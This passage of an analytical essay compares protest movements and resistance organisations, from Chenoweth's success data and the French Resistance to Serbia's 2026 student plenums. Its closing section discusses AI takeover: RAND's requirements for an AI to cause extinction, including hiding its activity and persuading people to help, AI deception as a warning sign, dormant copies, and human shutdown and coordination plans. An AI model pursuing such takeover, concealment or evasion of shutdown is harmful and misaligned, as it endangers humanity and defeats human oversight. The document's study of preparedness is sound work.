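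Dhar, who writes from the left, concludes that "someone else took the prize" in almost every case. That is fair for Madagascar and largely fair for Bangladesh. It is too harsh for Nepal if the protesters mainly wanted less corruption, since voters chose a party that promised it. Sri Lanka is similar. Protesters drove out President Gotabaya Rajapaksa in July 2022, parliament replaced him with an established politician, and troops promptly broke up the main protest camp. Two years later voters gave the presidency to Anura Kumara Dissanayake, whose alliance had held three of parliament's 225 seats. The protests had discredited the established parties, and Dissanayake's own party, founded in the 1960s, had the candidates and local branches to benefit.

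### How often campaigns succeed

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, keeps the most widely quoted count of successes and failures. Chenoweth's 2020 article covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. All were maximalist, meaning they sought to remove a national leadership or win independence. A campaign counts as a success if its actions achieved that goal within a year of its peak. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

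Success rates for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded. *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) still gives the same figure.

Chenoweth and Cebul use a newer dataset, in which 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns (46 per cent) between 1990 and 2020 succeeded. This is an average over thirty years, so it doesn't conflict with a much lower rate since 2010. They also compare success rates by youth participation. The rate was 40 per cent where few young people took part, 32 per cent where a moderate number did, and 56 per cent where more than half of the front-line participants were young. Their table does not separate campaigns with leaders from those without.

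Chenoweth's research group, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, reports a much bleaker figure on its web page: about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This figure must be based on a different set of movements or a different definition of defeat, because nearly a third of nonviolent maximalist campaigns could not have succeeded if nine in ten had lost.

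The definition of success also greatly affects how these movements are classified. Egypt in 2011 counts as a success because Mubarak fell. So does Madagascar, if the protests brought Rajoelina down, even though a colonel now rules. Kenya's protesters got what they first asked for, but would count as having failed if a researcher took "Ruto Must Go" as their aim. The Yellow Vests' defeat of the fuel tax would not be in the data at all.

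Other datasets try to fix this. In *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, Chenoweth and Kang recorded 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018, including campaigns that only wanted reforms, provided they lasted more than a week and drew at least a thousand people. *A win or a flop?* scores 34 nonviolent movements in authoritarian states on a 21-point scale that includes harm to society as well as gains, so a movement that removes a dictator but is followed by a civil war no longer looks like a simple success.

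The number of successful campaigns can also hold steady or rise while the success rate falls. In Chenoweth's data, 60 nonviolent campaigns began in the 2000s and 96 in the 2010s. If 40 per cent of the first group and a third of the second succeeded, that would be 24 successes in the 2000s and 32 in the 2010s. Phones and social media make campaigns easier to start, so more weak ones may now grow large enough to be counted. Chenoweth doubts that the decline is a statistical effect of this kind, because armed campaigns have become both rarer and less successful.

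### What lasts after a ruler falls

In a 2018 study of 112 young democracies in 80 countries, the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar found that the longer people had mobilised before the transition, the longer democracy tended to survive. He argues that a campaign lasting years has to build an organisation. That organisation gives the new government experienced leaders, ties it to people outside the capital, and leaves behind groups strong enough to oppose it. His main example is South Africa, where the struggle against apartheid lasted decades. By comparison, Egypt's uprising drove out Mubarak in 18 days.

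Jonathan Pinckney, Charles Butcher and Jessica Maves Braithwaite studied organisations more directly in 2022, using data on campaigns in Africa between 1990 and 2015. They found that countries tended to become more democratic when trade unions, religious bodies and other groups rooted in everyday life had taken part. Such groups, including the UGTT, exist for reasons other than protest, so they don't dissolve when the protests stop.

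Neither study can show that organisation itself made the difference. Countries with strong unions and churches may be better places for democracy whatever happens during the uprising. Kadivar also studied only countries that became democratic, so his result doesn't cover long campaigns that failed. And a campaign can include many unions without having a leader, as Sudan's did for much of 2019. The two studies are better evidence that movements need lasting organisations than that they need a leader.

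Chenoweth and Cebul say that movements should keep mobilising during the transition, because old elites can sabotage reforms once protests stop. They also argue that negotiated transitions tend to last longest and that groups with clear representatives have more influence in the negotiations. But Sudan's coalition had representatives, signed a deal and kept protesting, and the generals still overthrew it.

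### Does having no leaders cause failure?

Leaderless movements have become more prominent as success rates have fallen, so their structure may be to blame. PRIO says leaderless movements appear worse at getting around repression, staying nonviolent and bargaining. Chenoweth and Cebul make a similar argument, though they grant that such movements mobilise faster and are harder to repress completely.

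One reason for doubt is that governments influence whether movements have leaders. People in Hong Kong stopped leading openly after the government jailed the leaders of the 2014 protests, and Kenya's organisers expected their government to bribe or abduct anyone who stood out. Suppose 50 movements face mild governments and 50 face harsh ones. Sixty per cent succeed against mild governments and 20 per cent against harsh ones, whether or not they have leaders. But 40 of the movements facing mild governments have leaders, compared with only ten of those facing harsh ones. Then 26 of the 50 movements with leaders succeed, compared with 14 of the 50 without. Movements with leaders succeed almost twice as often, even though leadership has no effect in this example.

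The share of nonviolent campaigns with a clear central leadership also seems to have changed too little to explain much of the decline in their success. Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, a graduate student's paper based on Chenoweth's data, compared campaigns in 1945–1999 with those in 2000–2013. The share was 31 per cent in the earlier period and 33 per cent in the later one, counting each year of a campaign separately. When he allowed for other factors, central leadership was associated with higher odds of success in the earlier period and lower odds in the later one, but neither result was distinguishable from chance.

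This is weak evidence of no effect. The later comparison rests on only 84 observations, and the same model implies that a public backlash against repression multiplies the odds of success by more than 10,000, which cannot be right. The data also stop in 2013, before most of the movements now called leaderless. A campaign counts as centralised in the data if it had a parallel political party, which isn't quite the same as having somebody who could make a deal.

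Campaign size, defections and violent fringes changed more. In Holmberg's data, the average number of participants fell from about 580,000 to 155,000, and security forces defected in 13.5 per cent of campaign-years in the later period, down from 25 per cent. Chenoweth's article also found that average peak participation fell, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, likewise report more incidental violence. Holmberg found slightly better nonviolent discipline in the later period, but he measured how the main movement responded to a violent fringe and lacked that information for a third of the later cases.

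Smaller crowds may not explain the losses. Pinckney's *Friday on My Mind* uses the fact that protests in Muslim countries tend to be bigger on Fridays, when many people are off work and gather at mosques, for reasons that have little to do with how weak the government looks. In two datasets, these larger protests were less likely to win concessions, probably because governments learn more from a crowd they did not expect. Tufekci similarly argued that easy marches make poor signals. But the finding concerns single protests and immediate concessions, so a movement may still need large numbers over months to bring down a ruler.

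Having no leaders might cause participation to shrink and violence to grow. If nobody can recruit a union federation or restrain a few rioters, a leaderless movement will be smaller and more violent than it would be with leaders. A study that holds participation and discipline constant, as Holmberg's does, would then underestimate the harm of having no leaders.

In the 2020 article, Chenoweth argued that changes in the movements were the most convincing explanation, and that the idea of tougher regimes had little historical support. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth had come to regard the fall in defections as more significant than the growing reliance on street protest. Governments have trained soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, and borrowed forces from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Autocrats also share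 intelligence and advice.

The record of armed campaigns supports this later view. Only 8 per cent have succeeded since 2010. Armed groups usually have commanders, so a lack of leaders can't be why they lose, and whatever is defeating them may also be defeating protesters. However, the success rate of armed campaigns had been falling since the 1970s, partly because the superpowers stopped arming rebels after the Cold War, which would not have affected most protest movements. The case of the Muslim Brotherhood also supports the later view, since it had about as much hierarchy as a civilian movement can have and the army destroyed it within months.

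No study of protest movements is equivalent to Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders, where the outcome depended much on luck. Researchers would need to compare similar movements where something close to chance determined which had leaders. Until then, there is only weak evidence that having no leaders makes a movement less likely to topple a ruler. There is stronger evidence that having no leaders makes a movement less likely to decide what comes next. In Egypt, Bangladesh and Madagascar, researchers can trace how organised bodies took office after protesters had forced out the incumbents but could not replace them.

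A movement may not be free to choose a better structure. Ndung'u and Wanjiru argue that decades of privatisation and spending cuts, under programmes promoted by the International Monetary Fund, had weakened or dissolved the trade unions and cooperatives that once organised popular struggle in Kenya. Young Kenyans who wanted a union federation like Tunisia's UGTT would have had to build one while the police were looking for them.

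## Organisations that combine dispersal with common direction

A group can survive arrests and still act together if arrests can't destroy whatever its members use to make decisions. Suppose the thirty neighbours expect trouble with the police. In January they agree that the aim is to save the wood and that anyone may obstruct the builders in any way that damages nothing. They announce that they will go home if the council offers a route around the wood. They then split into six groups of five that hardly speak to one another. The police could arrest five of the groups without changing what the sixth is trying to do, and the council would still know which offer would end the blockade.

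The plan fails if the council offers something nobody foresaw, such as half the wood and a new playground. To respond to such an offer, the groups need a person or body that can decide for all of them, and the police will look for that person or body. So survivability and strategic capacity conflict much less when a group can make its decisions in advance.

### Mission command

Under what armies call "mission command", a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A lieutenant who loses radio contact, or finds that the enemy has blown up a bridge, can then do something else that serves the same purpose. The US Army's 2019 manual on the subject lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the things the approach depends on.

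The British admiral Horatio Nelson did something similar before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805. He explained his plan to his captains over dinner about three weeks beforehand, and added in writing that if they couldn't make out his signals, "no captain can do very wrong" by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. A French marksman shot him early in the battle. His fleet of 27 ships of the line went on to capture or destroy 18 of the enemy's and lost none of its own.

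Nelson had also wanted the fleet to anchor after the battle, because he expected a storm. His deputy, Cuthbert Collingwood, took over and did not anchor at once, and the British lost most of the captured ships in the gale that followed. Anchoring might not have saved them, since many were badly damaged. But although each captain could fight well without Nelson, someone still had to decide what the whole fleet did next.

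Mission command therefore passes the first of the five tests of strategic capacity, setting an aim, and it helps each part of an organisation change its tactics. It can restrain members if they accept the limits in the plan, but it gives nobody the authority to make a bargain or revise the aim. Hiroo Onoda, for example, was still following his wartime orders in 1974. Unlike a crowd, Nelson's captains also had years of training and a navy that could court-martial them.

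### Planned succession

A leader's successor can revise the organisation's aim. In the United States, the vice president is first in line for the presidency, followed by two leaders of Congress and then the cabinet. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. If five successors are in different places and each independently has an even chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 31 in 32.

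People also have to know who the successor is. After a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House until the vice president returned, and he misstated the constitutional order of succession. He made this mistake on live television in an undamaged capital. If an attack cut communications, several survivors might each believe they were next in line.

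Britain has planned for the loss of its prime minister and everyone in line to take over. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, who open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire and joining an ally's forces. The letter conveys one decision made in advance, but the commander can't ask for further instructions if the enemy then proposes terms.

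An organisation with a living successor can in principle pass all five tests, and Hezbollah passed some of them after Nasrallah's death. But it also needs a leadership post that people already obey, which a movement that has never had a leader lacks. This is why Jordan thinks bureaucracy helps armed groups survive.

### The French Resistance

After Germany defeated France in 1940, people formed small, separate resistance groups that printed newspapers, gathered intelligence and hid fugitives. A group that recruited only trusted friends was hard to find, but it was short of money and weapons and could speak only for itself. In London, General Charles de Gaulle claimed to lead the French who were still fighting. The American government doubted that many people in France had chosen him.

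Jean Moulin, a former prefect, parachuted into France in January 1942 to unite the resistance movements behind de Gaulle. He controlled much of the money from London and many of the radio links to it, which gave the movements' leaders a reason to listen. Even so, it took him almost seventeen months to assemble the National Council of the Resistance, which first met in a Paris flat on 27 May 1943. Its sixteen delegates represented eight movements, six political parties and two trade union federations. Some movement leaders had bitterly opposed including the parties, which they blamed for France's defeat. The council backed de Gaulle to head a provisional government, rather than General Henri Giraud, whom President Roosevelt favoured.

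Less than four weeks later the Germans captured Moulin. On 9 June they had arrested Charles Delestraint, who commanded the movements' joint Secret Army. Moulin called a meeting at a doctor's house near Lyon on 21 June to deal with the gap this left, and the Gestapo raided it. René Hardy, who was present, escaped. French courts later tried him twice for betraying the meeting and acquitted him both times. Moulin died within weeks, after being tortured. He could have named much of the Resistance's leadership but apparently gave nobody away, which helped the council survive.

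Unification made such arrests more likely because it required people from different movements to meet. If each of sixteen delegates had a 2 per cent chance of arrest in any month, independently of the others, the chance that the police would catch at least one would be 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28 per cent in a month and 86 per cent over six months. A separate movement could lose its delegate and little else, but once the delegates had met, any one of them might lead the police to the other fifteen.

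The council adapted by splitting Moulin's two roles as its chairman and de Gaulle's representative in France. Its members chose one of their own, Georges Bidault, as chairman, while de Gaulle appointed separate representatives. A bureau of five handled most business because gathering all sixteen members was too dangerous. The Germans continued to capture de Gaulle's representatives, including Émile Bollaert in February 1944, but the council kept working until the liberation.

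The National Council of the Resistance could do several things that no single movement could. Its support for de Gaulle made it harder for the Allies to treat him as a general without followers. In March 1944 it adopted a programme that both Communists and conservatives accepted, with plans for social security and for nationalising energy companies and large banks. As the Germans retreated, officials whom the Resistance and de Gaulle had chosen beforehand took over the prefectures, so the Allies never imposed a military government. Post-war governments then carried out much of the programme.

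The council was much less able to restrain its own side. Paris rose against the Germans on 19 August 1944, and the Swedish consul, Raoul Nordling, arranged a truce with the German commander. Bidault supported the truce, but Communist members and the Resistance's military leaders in the city rejected it, many fighters ignored it, and the council soon abandoned it.

The council set an aim, held its gains, and could deal with the Allies on behalf of the whole Resistance. It also changed course well enough to prepare for government while its members were still in hiding. But it failed to restrain its fighters or keep a bargain with the enemy, and it depended heavily on outside help. London supplied money and radios, and the Allied armies were mainly responsible for driving the Germans out.

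### Sinno on safe havens

Moulin's task was difficult partly because he had to build a central body within reach of the Gestapo. In *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond* (2008), the political scientist Abdulkader Sinno argues that the best structure for an armed group depends on whether it has a safe haven, an area its enemies can't enter in enough strength to disrupt its work. A centralised group with a haven can train specialists, punish commanders who change sides, and move its forces to where they matter most. Without a haven, a centralised group is fragile because its orders and supplies pass through a few people whom the enemy can reach. A loose collection of local commanders achieves less, but the enemy has to deal with each of them in turn.

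After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the main resistance parties kept offices in Pakistan, but the commanders they armed inside Afghanistan mostly made their own decisions. Killing or buying off one commander did not affect the resistance in the next valley, and the Soviets finished withdrawing in February 1989.

The loose structure then became a handicap. In March 1989 the resistance attacked Jalalabad with badly coordinated forces and failed to take it. President Najibullah, whom the Soviets had left in power, paid some commanders to stop fighting him and held on until 1992, a few months after Soviet aid ended. The victorious parties then fought one another for Kabul. The Taliban, a more centralised movement that appeared in 1994, captured or won over one local commander after another and took Kabul in 1996.

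In late 2001 American air power and the Taliban's Afghan enemies destroyed the Taliban's safe haven in Afghanistan, and the Taliban government collapsed within about two months. The Taliban rebuilt the movement largely from Pakistan. Their later record fits Sinno's argument and also shows how much a dispersed force can do with a protected leadership. They concealed the death of their founder, Mullah Omar, for two years, and chose a new leader after an American drone strike killed his successor in 2016. In June 2018 their fighters largely observed a three-day ceasefire. In 2020 their negotiators in Qatar signed a deal for American withdrawal, and attacks on American troops mostly stopped while the war against the Afghan government went on. They retook Kabul in 2021 and still governed the country four years later. By then they had passed all five tests, which do not measure whether a movement's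 aims are good.

Sinno's argument is difficult to test cleanly, because a strong organisation can create a haven by driving its enemies out, and because it's easiest to tell that a place was safe once the group has survived there. A haven can also weaken a leadership's claim to speak for people who are still in danger. De Gaulle was safe in London, but he needed a council of people inside France, who were not safe, to show that he had support there. It is unclear whether anywhere would be out of reach in a conflict with an AI.

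### The Resistance Operating Concept

A country that fears invasion can arrange much of this while its government still works. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the American special operations command in Europe began developing a method for doing so with Nordic, Baltic and other European partners. Otto Fiala's *Resistance Operating Concept* (2020), which came out of that work, describes resistance as an organised effort by a whole society, under its legal government, to recover territory from a foreign occupier. It covers methods ranging from strikes and underground newspapers to sabotage and guerrilla war.

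Preparation starts in peacetime, when parliament passes a law saying who may authorise resistance and who commands it. The government plans how some of its members could continue governing from abroad, and picks and trains a small core to stay behind. It also stores equipment, sets up communications, and keeps each group from knowing more than it needs about the others. Under occupation, the fighters, the underground and the ordinary citizens who supply them would all answer to the same government, wherever it was.

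Having a commander can also give fighters legal protection. Under the Third Geneva Convention, captured members of an organised resistance movement can qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other conditions, they belong to one side in the conflict and have a commander responsible for them.

In theory, such a country would pass every test, because everyone would know the aim and the exiled government could revise it, make agreements and return to rule. No country has yet tried the whole scheme under full occupation. Ukraine's law on national resistance took effect on 1 January 2022, less than eight weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, but the government in Kyiv survived, and people in occupied cities such as Kherson could pass information to an army still fighting nearby.

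Poland came closer in the Second World War, although it improvised. Its government in exile in London had a delegate inside the country, secret courts and schools, and an underground force, the Home Army, with several hundred thousand members. In March 1945 the Soviet authorities invited the underground's leaders to talks, arrested sixteen of them and tried them in Moscow. That July Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from the exiled government. Poland's underground was at least as well organised as France's, but the Soviets, whose army had driven out the Germans, did not want to hand the country over to it.

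Preparing for resistance also creates risks, because an invader would like to capture the list of people who have agreed to resist. Secret networks can also alarm the public they are supposed to protect. When Italy's prime minister disclosed in 1990 that the country had kept a network called Gladio in case of a Soviet invasion, many Italians suspected it of links to right-wing terrorism. Putting resistance into public law should make such suspicion less likely, although the names and hiding places still have to stay secret.

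### Serbia's student assemblies

On 1 November 2024, a concrete canopy at the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia, collapsed, killing 16 people. Students blamed corruption and blockaded their faculties, where they made decisions in open assemblies called plenums. Each plenum could send delegates to meet those from other faculties, but the delegates presented their plenum's decisions and had little freedom to make their own. Different people spoke to the press, so the government had no obvious leader to arrest or win over.

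A plenum is rather like the General Assembly at Occupy Wall Street, but it is made up of a faculty's students. This is a big advantage because enrolment largely settles who may vote, a question the crowd at Gezi Park could not resolve, and because the students see one another every week.

Serbia's students at first insisted that entering politics was not their aim, according to Mira Oklobdzija's *Serbian Students Show the World How It's Done* (2026). During 2025 they began calling for early elections, and then they prepared to contest them. They drew their candidates from experts and civil society, as Luisa Chiodi describes in *From plenums to ballot boxes*, and no student stood. Sadie Zarris's *From plenums to parliament* (2026) uses internal documents to describe the plenums' demanding rules for choosing the list. Only the participants' consent enforced these rules. The best-known person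 to lose out in the final vote, on 6 September 2026, was Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had backed the students since the protests began. His rejection shows that the movement had a real procedure for choosing representatives.

The Student List won the 25 October election with 53.01 per cent of the vote and 140 of the 250 seats. President Aleksandar Vučić, whose party had dominated Serbia for 14 years, had resigned in September to run for prime minister. His coalition won 103 seats, and turnout was about 68.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026).

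Factors other than the plenums also helped the students win. Vedran Džihić (2026), in *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia*, points out that established opposition parties stayed out of the race, which kept the vote against Vučić from splitting. Egypt's revolutionaries needed a similar withdrawal in 2012 but couldn't arrange one. The students also faced a government that pressured voters and controlled much of the media but still held elections and gave up its majority when it lost. Hong Kong's protesters also won a landslide, but in elections that couldn't give them control of the government.

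Winning the election has put the plenums in a new position, because the movement now has until mid-February 2027 to elect a government. Parliament first met on 17 November and must dissolve if it does not elect one within 90 days, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted* (2026). In the meantime, Vučić's old government technically remains in charge, according to ABC News' *Serbia sets presidential election for Dec. 27 after students won parliamentary vote* (2026).

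The movement chose its presidential candidate fairly quickly, naming Radomir Saičić, a chemistry professor, on 27 November, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list names presidential candidate* (2026). But the presidency is largely ceremonial, and choosing a prime minister has been harder. By 6 December four candidates had reached the second round of the plenums' vote, as Vreme's *Studenti o izboru Vlade, Šoškić o „vetiranju“* reports. They did not include Dejan Šoškić, a former central bank governor whom some of the list's MPs wanted. Vreme attributes his exclusion to a gap in the rules. When the plenums vetted candidates for parliament, neither approving him nor striking him off won a majority, so he became an MP but was no longer considered for prime minister. Several MPs wrote to the students asking them to reconsider.

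The students defended their pace. One faculty's account posted, "We choose slowly, but democratically," and law students in Belgrade argued that the constitution allows 90 days because nobody should pick a government in a hurry. Šoškić, who has an obvious interest in the matter, says in Glas Srpske's *Šoškić o izboru premijera i načinu odlučivanja među studentima* (2026) that the students had to build a system to protect their chosen leaders from the old government, but should now make quicker and more tactical decisions.

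Zarris returned to the subject after the MPs took their seats. *Serbia's plenums and the MPs they backed* (2026) argues that rules written for candidates don't yet fit MPs, and that the biggest open question is whether the plenums or the MPs have the final say. The movement can recall a delegate who ignores a plenum's instructions, but it can only try to persuade an MP. A government needs 126 votes in the 250-member parliament, so if fifteen of the list's 140 MPs refused to support the plenums' choice, the movement would have to find votes elsewhere or back down.

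Serbia's students have passed two of the tests. They set aims that most of the movement followed, and they changed course from blockades to an election campaign, which few leaderless movements have done without a separate group breaking away to form a party. They were also disciplined enough to agree on a single list. To do this they needed two years, universities that gave them a ready-made membership, and an opponent they could vote out. Chenoweth and Cebul, writing months before the vote, thought that lasting gains depended on turning protest into electoral and institutional influence, and the students now have considerable electoral influence. Džihić counts their horizontal organisation, ideological differences and lack of experience in government among the main risks. The students have yet to show that their plenums and MPs can make a bargain with each other and keep it.

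## What surviving humans would have to do together against an AI

People who survived an attack by a misaligned AI would probably have none of the advantages that Serbia's students had. The hope that they could win anyway depends on four claims:

1. People live all over the world, so an attack would leave many of them alive.
2. Dispersed groups can survive the loss of their leaders.
3. The survivors could act coherently, by working towards the same aim and changing course together.
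4. If they acted coherently, they could restore human control.

People who expect humanity to fight back against an AI should have to defend three claims separately: that humanity would survive almost anything, that the survivors would agree on a plan, and that a plan could still work by then. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, or accept both and doubt the third. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask people who predict extinction to defend each step of their argument in the same way, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest.

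### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. They hypothesized at the outset that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction unless everyone died.

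Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team worried more about disease. An illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

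Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a large enough release could leave nowhere habitable. Living far apart protects people only from attacks that have to reach each place separately, so it would not protect them from a change to the atmosphere they all share.

The team therefore could not confirm its hypothesis. It concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but possible if the AI met four requirements. It would have to aim for extinction, control key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, be able to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people, because it would need to go on hunting survivors after society had collapsed.

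The study gives good support for the claim that many people would survive most disasters, but 800,000 survivors spread evenly over the Earth's land would have about 190 square kilometres each. If everyone now knows 150 people and the disease kills at random, only about one survivor in 67 would know anyone else still alive. Real survivors would be less isolated, because whole islands or remote villages might escape together, but the people on one island might not know that the others existed. If one person in ten survived, each would still know about 15 others, and news could probably reach nearly everyone. Whether survivors could act together therefore depends heavily on how many there were. The study's argument did not require an estimate of that number.

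### Losing control with few deaths

Critics of the RAND study reply that a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone. One of their examples is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered almost at once. The bombing killed about 1,150 people by one count, or about one in 8,000 of the country's roughly 9 million inhabitants. Even with the soldiers and civilians killed elsewhere in the five-day campaign, the death toll was well under one in a thousand.

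The commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, made the decision to surrender for all 9 million people after the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht as well. Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers had already left for London, where they continued the war as a government in exile. Winkelman's surrender did not cover Zeeland, which fought on for several days, and the navy and much of the merchant fleet carried on from Allied ports. Under occupation, workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 against the persecution of Jews, and about 30,000 railway workers stopped work in September 1944 when the exiled government asked them to.

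The German occupation of the Netherlands shows that a country can lose its central command and still produce resistance, but the Dutch resistance could do little about who ruled. Most Dutch officials stayed at their posts, and most people obeyed the new authorities. The Germans crushed the February 1941 strike within days. They deported more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands and murdered nearly all of them. When railway workers went on strike in 1944, the Germans ran their own trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities, which contributed to a famine. The occupation ended only because Allied armies defeated Germany, and humans fighting an AI would have no outside army to help them.

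Without governments, humanity would have nobody who could order a surrender, as General Winkelman did in the Netherlands in 1940, and this might prolong the fighting. But an AI might not need anyone's surrender if enough people kept the power stations running because they needed the electricity themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic way to influence civilisation's future but may survive and even prosper. They point out that this could happen without a disaster, as people hand over more and more decisions to AI. There might then be no single event like Rotterdam to show everyone at once that they had something to resist.

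### What a response would involve

Most AI safety research is about preventing a loss of control, and plans for responding to one are recent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes emergency response among its measures for holding off a loss of control indefinitely. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on what to do once an AI is operating outside anyone's control. He separates accidents, such as automated systems triggering one another, from cases where an AI works against people. Automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges may be enough for many accidents, but an adversarial AI calls for deliberate measures that people keep in place until they are sure it is gone.

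Before people can act together against an AI, somebody has to recognise the threat. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are sensible things to look for, but an AI good at deception would also be good at hiding them.

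People then have to agree on what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a total of 50 participants, including current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players saw the attack as an act of war if China had done it, and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan, but if an AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought either response would make the other very hard. The organisers settled the matter by announcing, a week later in the game, that AI agents were to blame.

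Players in the exercises wanted a back channel to China, communications that the AI had not compromised, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines, which they said the United States lacked. In two of the exercises, they discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. These were two-hour exercises designed to produce ideas, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do. But the players had a working government, a chairman and a shared briefing, and survivors might have none of these.

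Shutting an AI down would be a much larger task. Gruetzemacher says an AI operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. In the mildest cases, a developer might only have to isolate one data centre. In more serious cases, authorities would shut down networks or whole groups of data centres. In the worst cases, they would cut power and production over wide areas, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would reserve such a wide shutdown for when humanity was about to lose control of its future.

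*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly by itself: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that would compete with the hostile AI or hunt it down. None appears reliable. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them, and ordinary buildings might protect many computers from the damage. A program able to defeat the hostile AI might itself be hard to control.

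Physically disconnecting the internet would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people working at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks even this would probably slow traffic rather than stop it. The AI would also remain on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

They would also have to keep the systems off until they had finished, because an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring power and networks too early could restart the crisis. The surest remedy would be to leave some systems off for good or replace them, but he doubts people would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

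Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, and he says one of its main limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination. These three parts of a response depend most on people in different places believing and trusting one another.

### Additive, weakest-link and best-shot tasks

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished joint efforts by how individual contributions combine. If thirty neighbours campaigning against a new road each put £20 into a legal fund, their effort is additive, and a neighbour who doesn't pay leaves the fund only £20 short. If the building site has thirty gates and each neighbour has to block one, they face a weakest-link task, because the builders need only one open gate. If the council must cancel the road if anyone finds a protected newt in the wood, they face a best-shot task, because only one neighbour has to find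 a newt.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link task was a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The whole island floods if the water rises above the lowest stretch. For a best-shot task, he imagined several batteries defending a city against a single incoming missile, which only one of them needs to hit.

Surviving as a species is close to a best-shot task, since one isolated community of a few thousand people might be enough. Dispersal therefore protects well against extinction. The AI has the weakest-link task, because it has to eliminate every such community. Noticing the danger is also a best-shot task, since one engineer can find the evidence, but that engineer then has to convince everyone else.

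Regaining control looks more like a weakest-link task. If people must shut down 100 sites, and each shutdown independently has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 100 work is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of complete success, people would need a success rate of about 99.3 per cent at each site.

Suppose that the AI has a single weakness, such as one factory it cannot replace, and that 100 groups look for it separately. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of finding and exploiting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A hundred groups with little chance of success can therefore do far better at a task that needs only one of them to succeed than a hundred very reliable groups can at a task that needs them all to succeed. Nobody knows whether such a weakness would exist. A widely distributed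 AI would be less likely to have one, for the same reason that Baran's distributed networks were hard to destroy.

Partial success may still be useful. On average, 95 of the 100 sites would go down, and if all the sites had equal computing power, the AI would lose 95 per cent of its total. If that made it too weak to do serious harm, the task would be additive and the attempt would succeed even though some sites survived. But if the AI could double its remaining computing power every month, it would be back to full strength in a little over four months.

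People might also get a second try at the sites still running. If they again had a 95 per cent chance at each, the probability of shutting down all 100 would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 78 per cent. A third round would raise it to almost 99 per cent. So people could still complete a weakest-link task if they had time to repeat it, the sites already shut down stayed off, and the AI didn't use the delay to spread.

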